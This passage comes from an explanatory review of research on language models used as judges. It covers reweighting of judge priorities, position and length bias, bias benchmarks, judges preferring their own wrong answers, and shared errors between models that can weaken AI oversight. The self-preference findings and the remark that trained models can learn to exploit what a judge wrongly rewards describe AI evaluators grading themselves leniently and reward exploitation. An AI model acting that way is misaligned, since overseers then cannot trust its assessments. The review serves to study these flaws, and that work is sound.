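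These weights describe the pattern of a judge's verdicts, not the process inside the model. Two results also suggest that priorities are only part of the explanation. Cao and colleagues looked at pairs where two judges gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

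In the other test, the researchers replaced parts of each judge's model with those of Qwen3.5-27B. Using its weights lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while using its perceptions lowered it to 73.9%. This is a reason not to attribute every disagreement to values, though it doesn't show that perception matters more, because the replacements weren't equally large.

### Higher agreement from the same perceptions

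In the most important experiment for the threshold claim, Cao and colleagues changed only the weights and left the language model and its attribute judgments alone. For each dataset, they fitted new weights to predict the reference labels on three quarters of the pairs, then tested them on the remaining quarter. Mean agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

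Agreement rose because the new weights combined the judges' existing assessments in a way that better matched the labels, not because any judge had become better at detecting differences between responses. So a larger model that agrees with people more often than a smaller one may simply weigh those differences more as people do.

RM-Bench accounts for a good part of the average gain. The researchers used only those of its pairs in which the preferred response was plain and the rejected one was longer and heavily formatted. The longer response won just 3.8% of the time, so always choosing the shorter one would score about 96%. Reweighting raised mean agreement on these pairs from 65.05% to 94.44%. The average gain across the other 16 datasets was 3.99 points.

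MT-Bench had the next largest gain, at 16.5 points. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the benchmark's human labels 51.3% of the time before reweighting and 80.2% afterwards. The model's attribute judgments already contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices, but someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

The experiment changed more than the weights, however. The judges gave each overall verdict in only one presentation order, and any verdict the software couldn't read counted as an error. The reweighted score uses attribute judgments from both orders and always produces an answer. On one set of summaries, Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.7% before reweighting, far below chance, and 61.1% afterwards. Unreadable verdicts or position bias could explain some of that increase.

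Reweighting also helps interpret gains from fine-tuning, which can change both perceptions and priorities. Fine-tuning three Qwen judges on all the training labels added 9.2, 6.8 and 4.9 points. Reweighting the same judges added 5.7, 4.8 and 3.5 points, so it matched more than half of each gain without changing the judges' perceptions.

The right weights depend on the dataset, and a judge with a fixed preference for longer or shorter responses can't do well on both Nectar and PPE Best-of-K. Choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, which has preferences from AI models, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness.

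On JudgeBench, reweighting lowered the average score from 73.2% to 70.9%, and the best judges' scores fell the most. Kimi-K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. The 463 training pairs may be too few to estimate 87 weights. A weighted sum of attributes is also a poor substitute for working out which answer is correct.

### The same judges on two kinds of label

Before any reweighting, the strongest judges did far better on JudgeBench than on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences from LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. The last two columns of this table average the scores that Cao and colleagues report for each dataset:

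| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert | Six benchmark-labelled sets | Eleven preference-labelled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 66.4% | 84% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7% | 63.7% | 82% | 64% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7% | 59.5% | 66% | 65% |

The JudgeBench test subset has only 154 pairs and the Arena-Expert subset has 449. At those sizes, Kimi-K3's margin of error is about 4 points on JudgeBench and 5 on Arena-Expert, so sampling error can't explain the 34.5-point gap between its two scores. Gemma's 21.9-point gap is also well outside its margin of error. The ranking of the two judges is less certain, because Kimi's lead of 8 pairs on JudgeBench could be chance and Gemma's lead on Arena-Expert is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

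Llama-4-Scout trails Kimi-K3 by 34 points on JudgeBench but is level with it on Arena-Expert, and their averages across all the preference-labelled sets differ by only about 3 points. A developer who tested judges only on human preferences would hardly notice that Llama-4-Scout is much worse than Kimi-K3 at identifying the right answer.

The two groups of datasets don't divide neatly into correctness and taste. Some of the benchmark labels concern instruction-following or safety, and people often prefer a response because it is correct. The pairs differ as well, since the two responses in an Arena-Expert pair might be almost equally good.

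### Noisy labels or different priorities

Low agreement on Arena-Expert could mean that the human labels are noisy, or that the judges and the voters have different priorities. If noise were the whole explanation, we could estimate the labels' accuracy with the earlier formula for independent errors, using the judge's accuracy in place of the raters'. If Kimi-K3 is as accurate on Arena-Expert as on JudgeBench (93.5%), its 59.0% agreement implies that the labels are about 60% accurate. The same calculation for Gemma-4-31B gives 71%. These estimates should match because they describe the same labels, but sampling error could account for some of the difference, and accuracy on JudgeBench may not carry over to Arena-Expert.

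Reweighting provides a better test, because nobody can learn to predict random errors. The gains on MT-Bench and Nectar show that many of the disagreements followed a pattern, which points to different priorities. On Arena-Expert, reweighting raised mean agreement by only 0.6 points, from 59.6% to 60.2%. Noisy labels could explain the small gain. But the researchers fitted only one set of weights per dataset, so the gain could also be small because voters had opposing priorities that cancelled out, or because the best weights changed from question to question.

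Having several people label the same pair helps distinguish noise from conflict between voters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

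Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In around a fifth of the disagreements, the request was vague and the two responses answered different readings of it. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

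I find that plausible, but the method can't fully establish it. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the raters, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6). Asking the same people to rate the same pairs again would show how much of the disagreement was random.

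Conflicting priorities also limit how many people a judge can agree with. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, no judge can agree with more than 60% of them on that pair. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A rater who puts accuracy first, one who wants the user to see a doctor and one who wants to reduce the user's anxiety may each prefer a different reply. But the paper also reports that annotators in two safety datasets frequently used their discretion arbitrarily, so the same set of labels can reflect both real priorities and noise.

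Most studies make raters pick one answer, which is part of the problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this with letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The second method records more information when the instructions leave room for more than one answer. With it, a judge also wouldn't lose points for choosing a response that the rater found equally acceptable.

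Some human priorities are a poor standard even when people hold them consistently. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered people's overall scores for a response. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. A judge that penalised factual errors more heavily would agree with those raters less but be more useful to someone who needed accurate information.

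The choice of raters matters for the same reason. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models, all now old, on 20 datasets of human judgments. On graded tasks, every model's scores correlated more strongly with non-experts' scores than with experts'. They speculate that non-experts and models rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. If so, a developer could raise a judge's agreement rate just by recruiting raters with less expertise.

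## Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer responses regardless of their quality.

Position bias usually lowers a judge's agreement with humans, because the human labels don't depend on how a developer later orders the two answers. The developer can detect this bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the judge's choice changes. Length bias can raise agreement, because people often prefer longer answers too. Swapping the answers doesn't reveal it, since their lengths stay the same.

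### Scoring a judge that goes by position

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of pairs. On the other 70%, it ignores the order and is right 90% of the time. If the order is random, going by position is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy is:

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 90% = 78%

Now suppose the developer shows every pair in both orders. The judge contradicts itself on the 30% of pairs that it decides by position, so its flip rate is 30%. Its score depends on how the developer treats those pairs:

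| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| One order, chosen at random | 78% |
| Must be right in both orders | 63% |
| Contradictory verdicts count as ties, worth half a point | 78% |
| Contradictory verdicts left out | 90%, on 70% of the pairs |

Showing the answers in a fixed order can distort the score further. This judge would get 93% on a test that always put the better answer first, and 63% on one that always put it second.

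On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues counted a judge's contradictory verdicts on a pair as a tie. Their human raters could also vote for a tie, so position bias could raise agreement by making a judge contradict itself on an evenly matched pair. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench excludes ties, which prevents this inflation but also removes the pairs on which the bias appeared.

If the judge returns probabilities, the developer can average them across the two orders instead. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 62.5%, so the developer would choose A. Averaging cancels a constant lean towards one position and keeps any difference in quality the judge detected. If it detected none, the average will be close to 50% and the choice will be little better than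 a guess.

The gain in accuracy from averaging over both answer orders can be modest. When Subramanian averaged Kev-4B's probabilities this way, its JudgeBench accuracy was 5.5 points higher than with the benchmark's original order alone. But Kev-4B happened to be less accurate in that order than in the reverse, and the gain over the mean of the two single orders was 3.3 points. On three other benchmarks, that gain was between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Also asking the question in three different wordings brought no consistent further improvement.

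### Flip rates from 2023 to 2026

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. Three judges then compared the two answers in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

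These judges are long out of date, and the test was hard because the same model wrote both answers, so they were often similar in quality. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues cautioned that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

Some judges prefer the second response. The two smallest judges tested by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose it in about 80% of attribute comparisons. A judge with that bias can prefer the same response in both orders on at most about 40% of comparisons, because doing so requires it to choose whichever response is shown first in one of the two orders. The two models were consistent on 16.5% and 10.6% of comparisons, while the other 19 judges ranged from 27% to 64%. Even the higher figures are well below 100%, presumably because many responses barely differed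 on the attribute being compared.

For overall choices, Subramanian's tests on JudgeBench allow a comparison by size. The table shows flip rates for the Kev models and for decision models from three other developers:

| Size | Kev | Other decision models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 68.0% | |
| 4B to 4.5B | 38.6% | pplx-flash 23.1% |
| 9B | 38.3% | Clef-flash 26.9%, DReX v1.5 18.0% |
| 27B | | Clef 21.1%, DReX-Max 10.6%, pplx-decider 7.7% |

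Kev's flip rate fell steeply between 0.8B and 4B parameters, then stayed at 38–39% up to 9B. This plateau isn't a general limit on judges of that size, since the lowest flip rate among the 9B models is less than half the highest. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as size.

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs. Kev-0.8B's 68% is worse than random, which only a real preference for one position can produce. A flip rate below 50% can also include ordinary inconsistency, which a developer can check for by sending the same request twice. Subramanian did this with 50 JudgeBench pairs for each of five hosted decision models. Four repeated every verdict, so randomness probably explains little of their 8% to 13% flip rates. The fifth, d1-ultra, changed 4% of its verdicts without any swap, so randomness probably explains a good part of its 9.1%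 flip rate.

Reasoning nearly removed position bias on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 flipped on 9.7% of pairs when it answered immediately and on 1.4% when it reasoned first. Claude Haiku 5.5 flipped on 29.3% without reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, flipped on 2.6% with it.

But a flip rate also depends on how hard the pairs are. Kev-4B changed its verdict on 38.6% of JudgeBench pairs but on only 15.5% to 19.8% of the pairs in three easier benchmarks. Judges seem to rely on position when they can't identify the better answer. If so, GPT-5.6's rate may be near zero partly because JudgeBench has become easy for it, and the rate could rise on pairs near the limit of its ability.

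Nor does a stable verdict have to be right. When a judge flips on a pair with one right answer, exactly one of its two verdicts is correct. This lets us split Kev-4B's results, using its single-order accuracy of 63.3%:

right in both orders = 63.3% − 38.6%/2 = 44.0%

The judge was wrong in both orders on the remaining 17.4% of pairs, so 28% of the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped were wrong. Position bias can't explain those errors.

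### How length bias can raise agreement

Now suppose the judge in the earlier example picks the longer answer, rather than the first one, on 30% of pairs. Its agreement then depends on how often the labels favour longer answers. If the rates that Cao and colleagues found for Nectar and PPE Best-of-K also held for the pairs that the judge decides by length, its agreement would be:

| Labels | Longer answer preferred | Judge's agreement |
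|---|---|---|
| No link with length | 50% | 78% |
| Nectar | 79% | 87% |
| PPE Best-of-K | 27% | 71% |

The flip rate is zero in all three rows. A developer using Nectar's labels might prefer this judge to an unbiased one that matches 85% of those labels, and a swap test would not correct the mistake.

Nectar's labels come from AI models, so they may contain the same bias as the judge. But people also tend to vote for longer answers. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang fitted a regression to Chatbot Arena votes and found that length influenced the votes more than any other style feature they tested. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, because the longer answers may also have contained more of what they wanted.

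Zheng and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2023 by padding answers without adding information. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy before the original. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

Recent judges also resist simple padding well. Subramanian used 150 answer pairs from CALM, a collection of bias tests. CALM's creators had lengthened the worse answer in each of these pairs. The judges that compared two answers directly, from Kev-4B to Opus 5.5, kept 94% to 99% of their verdicts after the change. These pairs were fairly easy, however, since the same judges were right on 85% to 89% of them before the change. Length may have more influence when the answers are closer in quality.

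### Taking length out of a leaderboard

Length bias could change the rankings on AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard. A GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to write more briefly or at greater length. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

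Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. Leaving out some notation, it is:

Pr(judge prefers the model) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ)

The function σ turns the total into a probability, as in the model of judges' priorities. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- φ·tanh(ΔL/s), the effect of length. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extremely long answer gets little more credit than a long one.
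- ψγ, which lets the model's advantage vary with the difficulty of the instruction, γ.

To get the corrected score, the researchers set ΔL to zero for every instruction, keep the other terms as fitted, and average the predictions. The score estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

If a model has no general advantage (θ = 0), φ is 1, and there is no difficulty term, the judge prefers the model's answer with 68% probability when it is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. When the two answers are the same length (ΔL = 0), the probability is 50%.

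The correction narrowed the range of win rates for the brief and wordy versions of the baseline to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than Arena voters did, although the voters also favour longer answers.

The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. It estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions where a model wrote more than the baseline with those where it wrote less. If the extra text made the answers better, part of the correction removes real quality gains from the model's score.

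### When the longer answer is better

Additional text improves an answer when it contains something the user needs, such as a missing step or an explanation of an unfamiliar term, but not when it repeats a point or hides a wrong conclusion. To measure length bias, a researcher therefore needs pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

RM-Bench provides them by pairing right and wrong answers in different styles. Its more elaborate answers are longer and often more heavily formatted, so the test covers style as well as length. Subramanian ran it on Kev-4B and on Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe:

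| Judge | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| Kev-4B with a reference answer | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Jev 1.14 with a reference answer | 89.7% | 90.1% | 89.6% |

Without a reference, Kev-4B loses 26 points when the elaborate answer is wrong, and Jev loses about 13. GPT-5.6 without reasoning loses 11 and Haiku loses 19, so recent judges still have this bias, even though padding alone rarely causes them to err. These figures come from a sample of 1,350 pairs. On the full benchmark of nearly 12,000 pairs, Jev lost 9 points.

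The reference answer removes the gap, but it also lowers Kev-4B's score by six points on pairs where the right answer is more elaborate, which suggests the bias had been helping it there. A judge with this bias would score higher than it otherwise would on a test made up mostly of such pairs.

It is hard to change the style of an answer without changing its quality. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one failed attempt. A user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better reply offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. The researchers had GPT-4o write a worse reply with attractive formatting, but it produced a well-organised, informative guide to arguing productively. An automated check found that this reply was the better one, so the researchers discarded the pair.

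### Adding biases on purpose

Zhou and colleagues' main tool is JudgeBiasBench, a test that covers 12 kinds of bias. For each kind, they started with 500 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset. To test length bias, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one while otherwise changing the content as little as possible. To test position bias, they moved the better response from first place to second without changing the text.

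Rewriting can change which response is better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten pairs again and kept only those where it still chose the response that people had preferred. This left 291 of the 500 length pairs. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs, covering seven kinds of bias, and found that the originally better response was still better in 97%. That is reassuring about the pairs in the test, but the filter would also drop any pair where the added length led Gemini to choose the worse response, and those may have been some of the hardest cases.

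The test's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all originally correct verdicts

If a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs and the change makes 20 of those verdicts wrong, its rate is 25%. Pairs that the judge got wrong from the start don't count, which is meant to separate bias from a lack of knowledge. Here are the rates for six of the judges, all from 2025 or earlier:

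| Judge | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% |

A judge can be strongly affected by one of these biases and only slightly by the other. Position had little effect on o4-mini but length had a considerable effect, while Kimi-K2 showed the opposite pattern. A good result on one test is therefore only weak evidence that a judge will do well on the other.

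The position test also detects only a bias towards the first response. If the earlier judge, which goes by position on 30% of pairs and is 90% accurate on the rest, favours the first response, it is right on 93% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 63% after the swap. Its rate, the share of correct verdicts that become wrong, is 30/93, or 32%. If it favours the second response, its accuracy rises from 63% to 93% after the swap. No correct verdict becomes wrong, so its rate is zero. The small Qwen3.5 judges that favour the second response could therefore look almost unbiased on this test.

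Not every changed verdict reflects bias. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong after the changes, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign that the added features biased it towards the worse response. The sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that went from correct to wrong, so a low but nonzero rate may partly reflect instability.

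### Bias and model size

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5B to 14B parameters. Some were generative judges, which write out a verdict, and others were discriminative judges, which score each response as reward models do. As size increased, accuracy rose for both kinds, and the overall bias sensitivity rate fell noticeably for the generative judges. The rate for the discriminative judges stayed low at every size, with only small fluctuations.

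All of these judges had already received training designed to reduce bias, which included worse responses made to seem better by features such as extra length or a confident tone. The trend therefore shows the effect of size after that training, and a family of models without it might behave differently.

The researchers suggest that larger generative judges rely less on superficial cues. For the discriminative judges, they think the flat rate probably comes from a training objective that compares the scores of different responses. Their results for 7B discriminative judges make the biased examples look more important than the objective:

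| Training objective | BSR without biased examples | BSR with biased examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compares one better and one worse response | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Compares one better response with several worse ones at once | 30.4% | 12.2% |

Both objectives compare scores, yet the rate stays above 30% unless the training data includes biased examples. The rate is more likely low and flat because judges of every size learned directly to give such responses low scores, which is simple enough for a small model to learn.

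Generative judges saw biased examples too, but they also have to reason in text and reach a verdict, which small models do less reliably. The sensitivity rate counts chance changes in verdict as well as biased ones, so it could fall with size simply because larger judges are more consistent. The larger Qwen3 judges in the rewording study by Bellibatlu and colleagues were more consistent. Running each judge twice on unchanged pairs would show how much of the trend is due to consistency.

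### Unbiased but not competent

A judge can pass these tests without being able to evaluate responses. For example, a judge that always picks the shorter response would have a length sensitivity of zero, because the rewriting shortens the better response and lengthens the worse one. A judge could also pick the alphabetically first response, in which case it would never change its choice when the responses are swapped and would be right about half the time. Gemma 3 27B came close to these results on the exam for physician assistants.

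The training experiment points the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B generative judge by the same method with and without biased examples. The last four rows show its agreement with the labels of general benchmarks, where it had to be right in both orders:

| Measure | Without biased examples | With biased examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias sensitivity rate | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| JudgeBench | 53.4% | 49.7% |
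| RewardBench | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| RMB | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Training cut the judge's sensitivity to a particular set of biases by almost half, but agreement didn't rise on any of the four benchmarks. The drop on JudgeBench is small enough to be chance. Even so, a judge that had become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones should have improved there.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity to bias is still useful, because accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. Two discriminative judges built on Llama 3.1 8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%. This difference matters most when a judge's scores serve as a training reward, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, such as longer answers.

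## Self-preference and errors shared between models

Judges often grade answers that they or closely related models wrote. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate such answers higher than their quality warrants. A strong model that picks its own answer over a much weaker model's nine times out of ten may be right, so to measure self-preference, researchers need a standard of quality that is independent of the judge as well as a count of how often the judge picks its own answers.

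### Comparing the judge with an independent standard

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, subtract one rate from another:

bias = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often its own answer is better

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 72 of those 80, and also in 12 of the 20 comparisons where the other answer is better. It therefore picks its own answer 84 times, 4 more than the number of times that answer is better, so its bias is 4 percentage points.

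That total combines two kinds of mistake that partly cancel out. The judge gave itself 12 wins it hadn't earned and missed 8 it had earned. If it had missed 12, its bias would be zero despite the 12 unearned wins. Researchers therefore look separately at the comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose. This judge chose its own answer in 60% of those, but that isn't clear evidence of self-preference, because a judge that can't tell which answer is better will choose its own about half the time by guessing.

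### Recognition and familiarity

Two explanations from 2024 shaped later research. The first is that a model recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries written by people and by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, models that are now long out of date. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy.

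The models also favoured their own summaries. If two models judge the same pair of summaries, one written by each, and both judge quality correctly, their preferences for their own summaries should add up to 100%. The actual totals were higher, so at least one model in each pair preferred its own summaries too strongly.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. The judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries, so better writing doesn't explain the result.

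Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation. The recognition training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices generally, which could have moved both scores together. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that now carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. Labels can evidently sway some judges, but this test doesn't show that judges recognise their own writing without them.

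The second explanation doesn't require recognition. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every probability were one tenth. Text that a model generated tends to have low perplexity for that model.

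Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reported that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. The comparison with people matters because clear writing may be both better and easier to predict. They concluded that judges favour familiar text, of which a judge's own writing is one example. If so, not letting a judge score its own answers won't solve the problem, since another model's answers may be just as familiar to it.

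### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used tasks with correctness labels, including maths problems (MATH500), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and coding problems (MBPP+). Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at pairs where exactly one answer was right.

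Much of the self-preference was justified. In about 97% of the MATH500 pairs where Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was the right one. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks.

The results look very different if we keep only the pairs where the judge was wrong and its opponent was right:

| Judge | Accuracy as a judge, MATH500 | Preferred its own wrong answer, MATH500 | Preferred its own wrong answer, MMLU |
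|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 86.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 32.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 29.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2% | 39.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2% | 34.3% | 73.4% |

The most accurate judge of maths was also the most likely to prefer its own answer when that answer was wrong. This matters for the threshold claim because average accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse at catching its own errors. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and picks its own wrong answer half the time, so it accepts 20 mistakes. A larger model gets only 10 wrong but picks its own answer in 80% of those cases, so it accepts 8. The larger model is the better judge overall, but it is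 less reliable on the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones people would most want help with.

The Llama judges, however, show no such trend on maths, and on coding Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong programs no more often than the 3B model did. The 86.2% average also gives each opponent equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven opponents, but those figures probably rest on few cases, because weak models seldom solve a problem that it misses. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the rate was 53%.

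On MMLU, the trend reverses when the other answer comes from GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-3B preferred its own wrong answer 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 21%. The 72B judge seems to have deferred to GPT-4o generally, so its lower rate is weak evidence that it judges stronger models well. When exactly one of the two models was right, it picked the right answer only 60% of the time.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answer 71% of the time when it gave a verdict immediately and 56% when it reasoned first. A version trained for long reasoning did so 35% of the time, but it was judging answers it had written itself, so the mistakes were not the same ones.

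### Separating self-preference from poor judgment

A judge that picks its own wrong answer might do the same with anyone's wrong answer, because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg and colleagues test this by swapping the author. They take a question that the judge got wrong, find another model that also got it wrong, and compare:

surplus = chance of picking its own wrong answer − chance of picking the other model's wrong answer

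The judge compares its own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer with the same better answer from a third model. If it picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, the difference is only 5 percentage points.

When applied to four earlier experiments with 37,448 comparisons in all, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. No self-preference remained for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than inferior summaries by other models. That result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior, and it does not cover the fine-tuned models.

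It would be a mistake to conclude that self-preference is only a tenth as serious as it seemed. The surplus was concentrated in the larger models on some tasks, as the MMLU results show:

| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | Surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
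| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The small judges mostly had trouble with the questions, no matter who wrote the answers. The large ones also had trouble judging their own answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B also had a surplus of 20 points, but it got only 20 questions wrong, and none of the Llama models had a surplus there. Part of the bias also remained on open-ended tasks, where *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a panel of other models as the standard. Reasoning helped less consistently than Chen and colleagues had found, and it seemed to increase the surplus for Qwen models.

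A judge can show a surplus without favouring itself as an author. A model that answers B to a question will probably also find an argument for B convincing as a judge, whoever wrote the argument. If the other model's wrong answer is C, the judge has less reason to pick it. This can't easily explain the whole surplus, because Roytburg and colleagues report consistent though noisier results when they kept only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. But the judge could still be responding to familiar reasoning or phrasing, which a different model could also share.

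### Errors shared between models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this wider effect. Their measure of how similar two models are, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just by being right:

CAPA = (O − C) / (1 − C)

O is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions. Models assign a probability to every option, so O is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities. C is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If their accuracies are p and q, and each question has m options, then:

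C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (m − 1)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. (With probabilities, p and q are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, with full confidence, and that they are both right on 75 questions and both wrong on 15. C is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they pick the same wrong option on 12 of those 15, O is 0.87 and CAPA is 0.63. If they always pick different wrong options, O is 0.75 and CAPA is 0.28. An older measure that records only right or wrong would have the same value in both cases.

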